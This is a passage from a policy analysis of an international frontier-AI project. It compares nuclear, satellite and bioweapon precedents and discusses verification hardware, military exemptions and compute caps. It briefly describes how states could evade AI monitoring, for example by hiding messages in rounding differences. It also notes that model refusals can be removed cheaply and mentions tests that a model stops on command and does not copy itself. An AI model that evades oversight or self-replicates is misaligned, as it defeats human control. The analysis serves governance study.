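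Managed access would work only partly for AI. Chemical production leaves traces that a host may not be able to remove in the few days before inspectors get in. But a data centre operator can stop a training run and clear the chips' memory in minutes, so inspectors who arrive later need records made while the chips were working.

The negotiations over a nuclear test ban are a different precedent. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered about three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

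A later treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. One method used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened showed the explosion's yield. Instruments so near a bomb might also have picked up signals about its design, so in 1990 the two governments agreed on rules that let the host block signals unrelated to the yield. The treaty entered into force that December.

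The experiment showed that rivals can take a measurement inside each other's most secret sites. But they measured only one physical quantity, at a time and place the host had announced. This did not help find undeclared tests, just as a perfect check on a declared data centre would not reveal a hidden one.

### Checks that hide the data

A design by Cankaya and colleagues is meant to verify AI computing without showing the inspector any of the data. It relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing one letter of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work out an unknown file from its hash. A device at the edge of the data centre would hash everything going in or out. The inspector would keep the hashes, and the host would keep the files. Later the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the host would send the matching files to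 a sealed facility, which would rerun the computation and check that it was what the host had declared.

Two rival governments would struggle to find a processor that both trusted. Cankaya and colleagues' device avoids the problem by splitting the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes to the inspector, so the host can check for itself that nothing else is sent.

Nobody has yet built the complete device, though researchers have prototyped one component, which rewrites network traffic to remove hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. Even a complete device would catch only data that passed through the monitored wires, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying out a disk. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on a similar system, concedes that the system it describes would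 not deal with data centres the inspector doesn't know about.

Rerunning a computation to check it can also give a slightly different result, because AI chips add many numbers in parallel and round the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to check a company's work on a proprietary model, accepts small differences. That may be enough for a customer, but a state could hide messages in those differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) therefore aims for reruns that match exactly, for use in a treaty between rivals.

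Some of the necessary hardware is already on sale. Nvidia's chips offer "confidential computing", which runs a program in a protected area so that neither side can see the other's data. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. The sealed facility that both governments would trust and the tamper-proof enclosures for servers are still proposals. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade the technical checks until much more research and testing is done.

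The sealed facility would be the worst part for the intelligence agency with the locked hall, because the agency would have to hand over real intercepts and trust that a building acceptable to its rival contained no hidden transmitter. A cruder idea from Scher and Thiergart looks more promising for that hall. Inspectors would limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips to speeds fast enough to carry text but too slow for the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require only minor changes to existing technology, though no two governments have tried it.

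The agency's 10,000 chips would then form about 78 groups, and inspectors would not need to see any code or prompts. The agency could still sort messages and look for software flaws, but it could no longer train its own large model. Inspectors would still have to enter the hall occasionally to examine the cables, with screens covered and computers logged off.

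## How did militaries respond when earlier technologies were offered for international control?

Serving officers have said almost nothing in public about a joint AI project, but their predecessors had to consider something similar in 1946, when the United States offered to place its atomic industry under an international authority. Archival records show that American generals and admirals were less hostile to the idea than one might expect, although they wanted to keep the bombs until they had proof that the controls worked. Three later decisions, on communications satellites, nuclear tests and biological weapons, required the armed forces to give up much less.

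### What the Joint Chiefs wanted before there was a plan

On 17 October 1945 President Truman asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, how much atomic secrecy to keep. He wanted a quick answer because he was about to meet the British and Canadian prime ministers. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1945-1947* (Schnabel, 1996) describes how the reply changed in draft. The Chiefs' strategy committee thought that publishing the information would start an arms race, and that the Soviet Union could veto any UN Security Council attempt to control the bomb. It advised keeping the secret for as long as possible.

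Robert Lovett, a civilian official in the War Department, objected that the American lead was a "wasting asset" and that the country could bargain better now than in five or ten years. General George Marshall, the head of the army, agreed and had his staff write another letter, which the Chiefs sent on 23 October. They still wanted to keep all existing secrets for the time being, but urged Truman to press for a political agreement while the monopoly lasted.

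The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946) explained their reasoning more fully in guidance they approved the following January. They thought atomic bombs would do the most damage to countries with concentrated industry, such as the United States. They concluded that the United States had more to lose than most if bombs spread, and should take the lead in finding a way to control them.

The Chiefs knew of no realistic way to inspect. A country with an atomic power industry would be only a short step from a bomb, and it could divert material a little at a time. They did not expect any great power to trust inspectors of other nationalities. Foreign inspectors in American factories would also see commercial secrets. Even a 99% effective inspection system would be "no guarantee". The Chiefs still concluded that the search for controls had to continue, because the alternative was an arms race. Most of their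 objections to inspection also apply to frontier AI.

The Chiefs also considered giving the Security Council its own stock of bombs, but could not find a suitable place to keep it. Governments would not agree on one custodian, and dividing the bombs among several custodians would give each one weapons for a surprise attack. The Chiefs preferred to explore making the United States the trustee for everyone, though they doubted that the Soviet Union would accept. They wrote that, in the meantime, the United States "should not destroy its bombs".

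The Chiefs' advice not to hurry rested partly on a bad forecast. They expected another great power to need five to seven years to build a bomb if it could get specialised equipment from abroad, and fifteen to twenty if it could not. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, about three and a half years after the forecast, with help from its spies at Los Alamos. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had given a much better estimate in September 1944. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. If the Chiefs had accepted that figure, their argument about a shrinking advantage would have been a reason to negotiate faster.

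### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to draft a policy. Its expert consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of what became *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March 1946. They believed that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to guess what a plant's owner intended. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would then not have to guess, because any government found running such a plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever its purpose.

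*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) explains that the authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the agreement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory. The United States would have handed over its bombs, material and factories in stages. National governments could still have run ordinary power stations on "denatured" material, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a weapon.

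The consultants acknowledged that the plan would probably speed up the end of the United States' monopoly, but they said the monopoly would disappear anyway.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who did not want merely to deliver other people's ideas, to present an American proposal. Baruch kept the international authority but let private companies mine and refine uranium. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no great power could block its own punishment. He also wanted to start with a survey of the Soviet Union's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, since Washington would give up little in the early stages and could stop before surrendering anything important.

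### The letters to Baruch

Baruch had trouble getting military advice. On 21 May, less than four weeks before he was due to present the plan, his aide Fred Searles met the officers representing the Joint Chiefs at the United Nations. Searles described an idea for storing bombs under UN control in the Azores, Cairo, Karachi, Burma and the Philippines, ready for use against a violator. According to Schnabel, the officers said they could not advise him until the Chiefs had decided their own position. The Chiefs then named General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, to advise Baruch on technical matters and secrecy.

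On 24 May Baruch wrote to seven of the most senior generals and admirals. Admiral William Leahy, who presided over the Joint Chiefs, replied that the only practicable course was to outlaw the use of atomic bombs except in retaliation for an unlawful atomic attack. A majority of the Security Council would have to authorise the retaliation, and no member could veto it. Leahy did not want the United States to sign any treaty limiting its production of bombs until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspection methods had been developed, tested and found to work.

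Leahy's conditions would have meant a very long wait, since the main peace treaty with Japan took effect in 1952 and a final settlement with Germany only in 1991. Leahy could not have known that, but tying an agreement to unrelated negotiations can postpone it indefinitely, even when the official who sets the condition sincerely wants the agreement. General Dwight Eisenhower, by then head of the army, also told Baruch that the United States could not yet limit its ability to produce the bomb, because he thought American possession of it deterred aggression.

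Other officers resisted a promise to disarm even at the end of the process. State Department records of a meeting with Baruch's team show that Admiral Richmond Turner worried that many people seemed to think the United States had agreed to destroy its bombs once the international authority was working. He thought this might be dangerous and wanted a final opinion from the Joint Chiefs before anyone made such a commitment. One of Baruch's colleagues replied that control might be simpler if no bombs existed anywhere, but admitted that it would then be unclear how to deal with a violator.

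### The Soviet reply and the end of the talks

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal five days later. Gromyko wanted a treaty that would ban the making and use of atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

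Each plan required the other side to take the first large risk. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to show foreigners its uranium deposits and give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs, while Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they could be confident that Soviet laboratories had stopped work. The Soviet government also objected to an authority that would own industry on Soviet soil and answer to a United Nations in which the United States could usually count on a majority. In July, soon after the talks began, the American armed forces tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

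Neither government negotiated wholeheartedly. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Truman administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. Historians think the Soviet leadership didn't expect Washington to accept the Gromyko plan and may have hoped to learn about the American programme.

The UN's atomic commission approved the American position at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman told Baruch that the result was "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal", but the vote had little practical effect because the Soviet Union could still block action in the Security Council. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, covers the talks until their suspension in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the first Soviet test. By then the United States had more than 100 bombs, up from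 fewer than 20 in 1947.

It is hard to show that the American military caused this failure. Baruch was talking about sure punishment before he wrote to the officers, and he had other motives for changing the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, such as protecting private business. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The officers therefore mostly reinforced what their civilian superiors already believed. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. Even if the Chiefs had offered to destroy the bombs first, Congress would probably have refused, and Stalin might have built his own anyway.

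Much less is known about how the Soviet military responded. Stalin decided atomic policy, and the negotiating record covers what his diplomats said in New York but not what his generals advised.

### Intelsat and the Pentagon's own satellites

Communications satellites were an easier case because the United States could share one system and build another. In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). COMSAT (1978) describes its task as building a worldwide commercial system in cooperation with other countries. The international partnership, Intelsat, began in August 1964. Comsat managed it and at first held 61% of the shares. The Pentagon decided to stay partly outside Intelsat, which is the model for MacAskill's proposal.

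At first the Pentagon was interested in sharing. Its own programme, Advent, was meant to put large satellites 35,786 kilometres above the Equator at a time when American rockets had barely reached low orbit. The Space Review recounts that Advent fell behind schedule, cost far too much and suffered from rivalry between the armed services. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1962 and planned smaller, simpler satellites that needed very little ground control. If it rented a commercial service, it might not have to pay for those either.

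In October 1963, after the electronics company Philco had won the competition to build the simpler satellites, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, put the project on hold and opened talks with Comsat. Abram Chayes's *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* shows that the arrangement was still unsettled in 1964. Chayes did not know what McNamara thought, but he wanted any deal to leave several options open, including the government sharing the commercial satellites or Comsat putting up separate ones for it. European governments were preparing to negotiate over the same system, and a congressional subcommittee was to begin hearings on military use the day after the memorandum.

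The talks ended without a deal in the summer of 1964, and the Air Force went back to work on its own satellites. According to The Space Review, the main reason was that commercial suppliers could not meet many of the Pentagon's requirements, particularly for secure communications. Foreign ownership probably made an agreement harder. Partners in a shared satellite would have wanted some say in how it was used, and a European government might not have wanted its telephone company to help carry orders for an American war.

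According to the U.S. Space Force, the U.S. military launched 26 satellites of about 100 pounds each between June 1966 and June 1968. They carried voice messages and photographs for American forces in Southeast Asia. The system was experimental but remained in use for ten years. The Pentagon later also bought commercial satellite services for work that did not require high security. Intelsat's permanent agreement, opened for signature in 1971, allowed the organisation to offer specialised services "other than for military purposes", but armed forces could still use its ordinary public circuits.

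McNamara's choice looked wiser as American control of Intelsat declined. Whalen writes in *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure* that it was clear by 1964 that Comsat would not control the future of satellite communications. The 1971 agreement required Comsat to stop managing Intelsat by February 1979. If the Pentagon had relied on Comsat's majority, it would have had to renegotiate with a changing group of owners during the Vietnam War.

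The Pentagon got the separate system it wanted for its own communications and had little reason to oppose Intelsat itself. It could leave because its system was small, cost relatively little and worked without the commercial one. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be a separate national model about as good as the shared one. That would cost far more than 26 small satellites, and the proposals that ban training outside the shared project would forbid it.

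### The price of supporting the test ban

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, after talks on inspections for them had failed. Foreign governments could detect most of the banned explosions from a distance by collecting radioactive dust or listening for the blast.

The Joint Chiefs had opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, and they disliked parts of the limited one too. The Soviet Union had tested much larger bombs than the United States, and American engineers wanted atmospheric tests to learn how nuclear explosions would affect missile silos and radar. President Kennedy kept control of the negotiations. He announced in a speech on 10 June that he would seek a ban, and the team he sent to Moscow in July included no representative of the Chiefs. The treaty was already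 signed when the Chiefs testified in August. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told senators that he would probably have opposed it if the government had not already signed.

Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support to win the two-thirds Senate vote that the treaty required. They agreed to support it if the government accepted four safeguards. The government would have to keep testing underground on a large scale, maintain modern weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and improve its ability to detect foreign tests. Kennedy gave Senate leaders written assurances, and in September the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

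The safeguards made the treaty less effective as arms control. The United States carried out roughly twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before it, and nearly all the later tests were underground. The treaty did greatly reduce radioactive fallout, the main reason many ordinary people had wanted it. The military could not prevent the agreement but had considerable influence over the weapons programme that followed.

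### What hawks can extract

Most senators cannot judge for themselves whether a nuclear treaty is safe, so they look to people they trust. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz explain that this gives hawks leverage, because an endorsement from someone who normally distrusts arms control is more persuasive than one from someone who usually supports it. A president with a dovish reputation needs a hawk's endorsement most, and may have to offer weapons programmes or other concessions to get it.

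Suppose a senator thinks a treaty is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The president would sign 95% of safe treaties but also 80% of unsafe ones, so his signature alone should raise the senator's confidence that the treaty is safe only to 54%. The generals would endorse 90% of safe treaties and 20% of unsafe ones, so their support alone would raise it to 82%.

Paying for the endorsement can make it weaker evidence that the treaty is safe. If the president offers enough money that the generals would also endorse 60% of unsafe treaties, their support should raise the senator's confidence only to 60%. The evidence need not weaken if the money is spent on making the treaty safer, such as on the better detection of tests that the Chiefs demanded in 1963.

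The Obama administration faced this kind of bargaining in 2010 over New START, a treaty with Russia that limited long-range nuclear weapons. The administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, but Senator Jon Kyl, who had pressed hardest for more money, still voted against it.

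A treaty can also fail despite military support. In 1999 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs backed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and President Clinton had promised a new set of safeguards. The Senate still rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Most Republicans doubted that the United States could detect small tests or maintain its warheads without testing them.

If a joint AI project came before the Senate as a treaty, the Pentagon might ask for money for its own computing centres, or for the right to keep training a national model. But an equivalent of Kennedy's promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests would be harder to arrange. A large data centre kept ready to resume frontier training would already contain most of what a government needed to cheat, whereas a test site in the Pacific is harmless until someone explodes a bomb there. Steps that made the hedge more convincing to the Pentagon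 would therefore also worry the other members more.

A president may not need the Senate's consent to an international agreement. The Intelsat agreements, for example, took effect without a Senate vote on them as treaties. Without such a vote, the military would have less chance to bargain in public, though it could still try to persuade the president or refuse to use the shared system.

### Biological weapons and a low military value

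On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. Britain had proposed an international ban that summer, but Nixon did not wait for other countries to agree. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce. The American stocks were gone by 1973.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of offensive biological warfare. They lost because even many people in the Pentagon thought the weapons had little use. Germs take days to disable soldiers, the wind can carry them back to the attacker's own troops, and a commander cannot plan a battle around them. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, had asked for the review that led to the decision and favoured giving up the weapons. Jonathan Tucker's history, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), also attributes the decision to the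 concern that cheap biological weapons would mainly help poorer countries that couldn't build nuclear ones. Nixon told his speechwriter that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

Nixon let the military keep its more useful weapons. The United States gave up only the first use of lethal chemical weapons, so it could keep a stockpile for retaliation. It also continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The armed forces therefore lost little, and the Joint Chiefs did not mount a long public campaign against the concession.

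The decision made it easier to reach the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States had given up its weapons because it did not need them, so Soviet cheating was dangerous but did not make the American decision an obvious mistake. An army that had given up a capability it relied on would have been in a much worse position.

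In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite a clear presidential order to destroy it. The CIA had no accepted military use for the poison. Officials who depended on a forbidden AI model would be much more tempted to keep a copy, and it would be easier to hide.

### Value, substitutes, checks and presidents

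| Case | Military value | Available substitute | Checking | President's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Very high | None of similar power | No method that officers trusted | Real at first, then weak |
| Intelsat, 1964 | High for secure messages, lower for routine ones | Separate military satellites | Not needed | High for the commercial system |
| Test ban, 1963 | Moderate | Underground tests | Mostly possible from a distance | High |
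| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Nuclear and chemical weapons | None | High |

Whether the military had a substitute for what it gave up seems to explain its behaviour better than whether it could catch cheaters. Officers accepted a test ban they could largely verify, but they also gave up biological weapons with no verification. In both cases they kept another way to do most of what they wanted. In 1946 they had no substitute for the bomb, and they set conditions that no government could meet quickly.

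Presidential commitment also mattered. Kennedy and Nixon made their decisions before the Chiefs could organise much resistance. But inferring commitment from success is risky, because Truman might look more determined if Stalin had accepted his offer, and Kennedy would look naive if the Senate had rejected the treaty.

Four cases are too few to establish which factor was decisive. The cases with substitutes also had more committed presidents, so the effects of the two factors are hard to separate. The proposals also differed, since only the atomic plan would have transferred ownership of a vital military technology to an international body. Intelsat was mainly a commercial service, the test ban restricted one activity, and Nixon's renunciation began as a national decision. All four cases mainly concern the United States, and Soviet generals had no free legislature or press in which to oppose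 an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the well-documented atomic negotiations are a single case, in which one large shock might have produced a different result. They suggest learning more from how officials reasoned during the negotiations than from the outcome.

In 1946, one of the Joint Chiefs' arguments for international control was that the United States was unusually vulnerable to the weapon it had invented. Current Pentagon officials rarely make this argument. A modern officer could make it about cyberattacks, since American hospitals, banks and power companies depend heavily on software. If frontier AI made attack much easier than defence, that officer might see a shared limit on AI as protection. But the Chiefs had already seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and no comparable AI disaster has happened to persuade today's officers.

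### How frontier AI differs

In 1946 the US government owned the atomic plants, so Truman could offer them to an international authority once Congress agreed. Companies own most American frontier AI. To hand it over, the government would have to buy it, compel its owners or persuade them with contracts. The Pentagon is a customer of these companies, but unlike the army in 1946 it does not run the laboratories. It might therefore have less power to stop the companies from joining an international project or to make them comply with one.

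Private ownership has some precedent. When Congress created Comsat in 1962, AT&T, the main US telephone company, had just put its own Telstar satellite into orbit. Congress gave Comsat control of international satellite communications and allowed telephone and telegraph companies to own up to half of the company. But Congress acted before satellite communications were a large business. AI developers already sell to much of the economy, so they have more to lose, and more customers would lobby on their side.

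Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference in what the leader would give up. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains less from each additional bomb, so its generals may eventually decide that they have enough. AI has no obvious point at which better models would stop being useful. The economic benefits of atomic power were also uncertain in the 1940s, while AI is already in wide civilian use. A defence ministry opposing a joint project would therefore have commercial allies that Leahy and Eisenhower lacked.

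The pace of AI development may cause the greatest difficulty. Negotiations over the Baruch Plan lasted about 41 months, and the basic materials for a bomb remained uranium and plutonium throughout. AI talks of that length would last nearly six times as long as the seven-month American lead that Finke estimates. In that time, companies would release many new models and probably find ways to train good ones with less computing power, so negotiators would have to keep revising any limit they set.

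Leahy's demand to see inspection tested before signing was reasonable because he expected America's rivals to need many years to copy the technology. With AI, the lead that makes other governments want to bargain with Washington would probably disappear during the testing. To use that lead, a president would have to ask the Pentagon to accept an agreement while engineers were still testing the inspection methods. Truman's Joint Chiefs refused to do that even though they thought their lead would last for years.

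## Which designs could meet the objections, and at what cost?

American officers conceded more easily when they kept a substitute for what they lost. Five designs might make losing control over frontier AI similarly tolerable. An agreement could exempt military work, or give every member its own copy of the joint model. It could admit only allies, or limit cooperation with rivals to safety research. Governments could also accept equal limits on what each of them trains, without a joint project. Officials have hardly discussed these designs in public, so predictions of their reactions have to be based on how they have acted.

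### Military exemptions already in force

A military exemption is a clause that leaves military or national security activity outside an agreement. Governments have included one in several recent texts on AI. Two older exemptions in nuclear law show how such a clause works when an agreement provides for inspections.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply AI and on organisations that use it. *Article 2* exempts AI systems in so far as someone, whether an army or a contractor, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The words "in so far" mean that the exemption covers those uses rather than the whole product. Suppose a company sells a program that counts cattle in satellite pictures, and an air force modifies it to count tanks. Under *Recital 24*, in the law's explanatory preamble, the air force's use is exempt, but the company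 keeps any duties it has towards farmers. If the air force later lends its modified program to the police, the police must make sure that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission summarises the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes, but the exemption in the law is broader. Soldiers can use nearly all frontier models, though few are designed only for them. The military clause mentions only AI systems, while two other paragraphs of the same article mention "AI systems or AI models". Roughly, a model is the trained component and a system is the product built around it. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe therefore probably keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry is one of the customers. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before release.

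Other European law may fill part of the gap. Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, notes that data protection law can still apply when a system processes personal data, although that law has its own national security exclusion. The forum also describes the line between national security and public security, which includes ordinary policing, as blurred. An agency that does both kinds of work has an incentive to describe as much of it as possible as national security.

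The recital justifies the exemption partly by the "operational needs" of national security work and partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. For defence, it calls international law the more appropriate framework. But governments have not yet agreed on a military AI treaty, so for now that framework is mostly the general laws of war.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, excludes national defence from its AI convention. A country also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they respect international law, human rights and its own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency's exemption is therefore conditional, though its own government will usually judge whether it meets the conditions. According to the explanatory report,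 the convention covers every stage of an AI system's life, including building a model and fine-tuning an existing one. The exemption covers the same stages, so an agency could fine-tune a commercial model on intercepted messages without applying the convention.

Governments excluded military AI even from the work of a scientific panel that cannot give orders to anyone. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote in August, sets up the panel and a dialogue between governments, and limits both to "the non-military domain". The Assembly had already addressed military uses in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which came through its disarmament committee and affirms that international law applies to them. The panel can presumably still assess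 how well a model finds software flaws, since these also affect banks and hospitals, but not how an army uses the model.

The nuclear exemptions are older and more precise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make nuclear weapons but lets them build submarine reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects those countries, needed a rule for uranium in permitted military uses. Under paragraph 14 of its standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972, a country can exempt such uranium from inspection. The country must first declare that the uranium will not go into a bomb and agree with the agency on when inspections stop. It must then keep the agency informed of the amount and composition of the uninspected material. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's consent may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge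 of the military activity". By 2025 no country had completed such an arrangement, though Australia and Brazil had opened talks about submarines.

The United States has a broader exemption in its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than a standard safeguards agreement. The US protocol took effect in 2009. It excludes any case in which inspectors would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to associated places or information, and the US government decides which activities qualify.

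| Text | What it exempts | What remains covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems, in so far as their use is exclusively military or for national security | Systems that also have civilian uses; military systems moved to civilian or police work |
| Council of Europe convention | All national defence; national security, if the country chooses | Other public uses and risks from private ones; human rights law still binds the exempted agencies |
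| UN scientific panel | The whole military domain | Scientific assessment of civilian AI |
| Standard IAEA agreement, paragraph 14 | Uranium in military uses other than weapons | Reports on its amount and composition; inspection once it returns to peaceful use |
| US Additional Protocol | Whatever Washington considers directly significant for national security | The rest of the declared civilian nuclear industry |

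### What an exemption would do to a joint project

These precedents suggest that a military exemption would be the natural concession in any AI agreement, and the Pentagon would probably ask for one. An exemption would let armed forces keep their present models and would keep inspectors out of classified halls. It would also protect armed forces from a cut-off if they kept their own suppliers, as the Pentagon kept its own satellites outside Intelsat. The objection about distinguishing military from civilian use would remain, because someone would still have to decide which data centres are military.

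A military exemption would weaken a ban on training outside the project much more than it weakens the existing AI texts. Those texts mainly regulate how people supply and use AI, so the EU AI Act still protects a hospital patient whatever the air force does with the same model. But if military training were exempt from the ban, companies could escape it by training in an army's name. If the ban covered military training, the exemption would let armed forces run old models but would not give them new ones.

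The American nuclear exemption does little harm because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so inspectors are not there to find out whether it has a secret bomb programme. That reason would not apply to an agreement on frontier AI, because other members would want to know, above all, what the American and Chinese armed forces were training.

### National copies of the joint model

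The members could instead give each country the weights of every model the project deploys, with a legal right to run them, fine-tune them and keep them after leaving. They could also commit in the treaty to deliver each new version within, say, 30 days of its civilian release, which would match Hegseth's rule. Each agency would run the model itself, so no partner would see its prompts.

This design would protect against a sudden cut-off better than any voting rule could, though partners could still withhold the next version. It would also reduce the disruption to existing work if the joint model was at least as good as the one it replaced. The benefits would be uneven, since a country needs its own chips to use a copy. New Zealand might have the same legal rights as the United States but be able to run only a tiny fraction as many copies.

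National copies would make theft easier. Suppose nine founders each hold a copy, and each copy has a 3% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24%. The 3% is illustrative, and founders with strong agencies would guard their copies better than others. But a thief needs only one copy and would target the founder with the weakest security.

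The copies would also conflict with the plan they were meant to save. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal or realistically alter to make it unsafe. With present methods, anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model, so no national copy would meet that definition. The copies would stop the United States from depriving its partners of the model by seizing the data centres, which is one of his aims, but they would defeat his aim of letting the project slow the most militarily valuable uses of AI and ban some especially dangerous ones.

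### The exemption dilemma

The NSA might receive a copy of the model and want to fine-tune it on foreign software, so that it finds flaws faster and no longer refuses to write attacks. If the rules allow this, the other members have helped build a cyber weapon they cannot see, and the project controls only the less dangerous uses. If the rules forbid it, the NSA gets a model that may be less useful than Mythos, which it already has, and the Pentagon has its strongest reason to stay out. A government that badly wants a joint project might accept either outcome, though the project's founders intended neither.

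Notification is the mildest remedy. Each member could tell the others, as under paragraph 14, which version of the model it had taken into secret use and on roughly how many chips, without saying why. The partners would know the scale of each military programme, which might calm exaggerated fears. Members could report once a year, rather than at the time, to avoid revealing preparations for an operation.

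But the IAEA's rule relies on two properties of uranium that model weights lack. Uranium taken for submarines leaves the civilian stock, whereas a member can declare one copy of a model and secretly make twenty. Uranium also comes back under inspection when it returns to a civilian plant. A military model never has to come back, but the methods engineers learned from it can spread unnoticed into civilian products. Even for uranium, critics have long worried that a country could declare uranium as submarine fuel and then use it in a bomb.

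Shared safety standards would do more. Members could agree that any military version of the model must pass certain tests before use, for example that it stops when an operator tells it to and does not copy itself to other machines. Each armed force would run the tests on its own network and report only whether the model had passed. Generals also want a model that obeys them, so their interests here largely match those of their partners. Their interests match much less on offensive cyber operations, where the partners fear the capabilities the army wants. Outsiders also could not confirm the results, and Hegseth wrote in his memo that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, which suggests that a hurried military might use a model that had failed.

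The most useful remedy is probably a cap on the computing power that a member may spend on training a military version. If the joint model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the cap might be 1% of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP. An agency with 10,000 H100 chips would reach the cap in about a month. The cap would allow ample compute for fine-tuning but far too little to train a successor from scratch. Inspectors could check compliance without knowing what the model was for, but they would still need some access to secret data halls.

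A cap would not prevent harmful uses that need little training. Researchers have removed the refusals from openly available models for a few hundred dollars. An agency could also connect the model to better tools, or run thousands of copies at once to search for software flaws, without further training. And if the joint model were good enough to do AI research, a member could use its copy to work on more efficient training methods. MacAskill's draft is meant to keep this ability out of models that members train themselves, but the project's own model would probably have it.

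Whether the dilemma is fatal therefore depends on what the founders most want to prevent. If it is a secret race to build more capable models, they can tolerate a good deal of military use, provided the cap holds. If it is AI-assisted cyberattacks or surveillance by states, no version of the exemption will satisfy them, because it would protect those uses.

### A project confined to allies

Keeping rivals out would considerably weaken the fears of a cut-off and of exposed secrets. In Belfield's version, the United States would be in charge, so the Pentagon could probably keep working much as it does now. Military and civilian uses of the model would be no easier to separate, but allies might agree to allow both. Allied armed forces would benefit less, since the United States could still cut them off unless they also received votes or copies of the model.

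Belfield claims that an allied project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than one run by a single country or by large technology companies. It would at least let more governments see what was happening. But China might find an alliance that pools its money and controls the supply of chips more threatening than a few competing American firms. MacAskill wants his project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that it has enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. China would see the larger training runs long before any slowdown, and would have no guarantee that the slowdown would happen.

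Barnett and Scher compare several futures and rate a purely American national project as high-risk for war, loss of control over AI and locking in bad government, but low-risk for misuse by terrorists. They do not rate an allied project separately. Allies with real votes might reduce the risk that one government abuses the technology, but a project built to outrun China would carry most of the same risk of war. The ratings are untested judgements by two researchers who openly favour an international halt. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of his five phases. By then the allies might have less reason to offer an agreement, and China might have less reason to trust it.

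### Safety research that rivals could share

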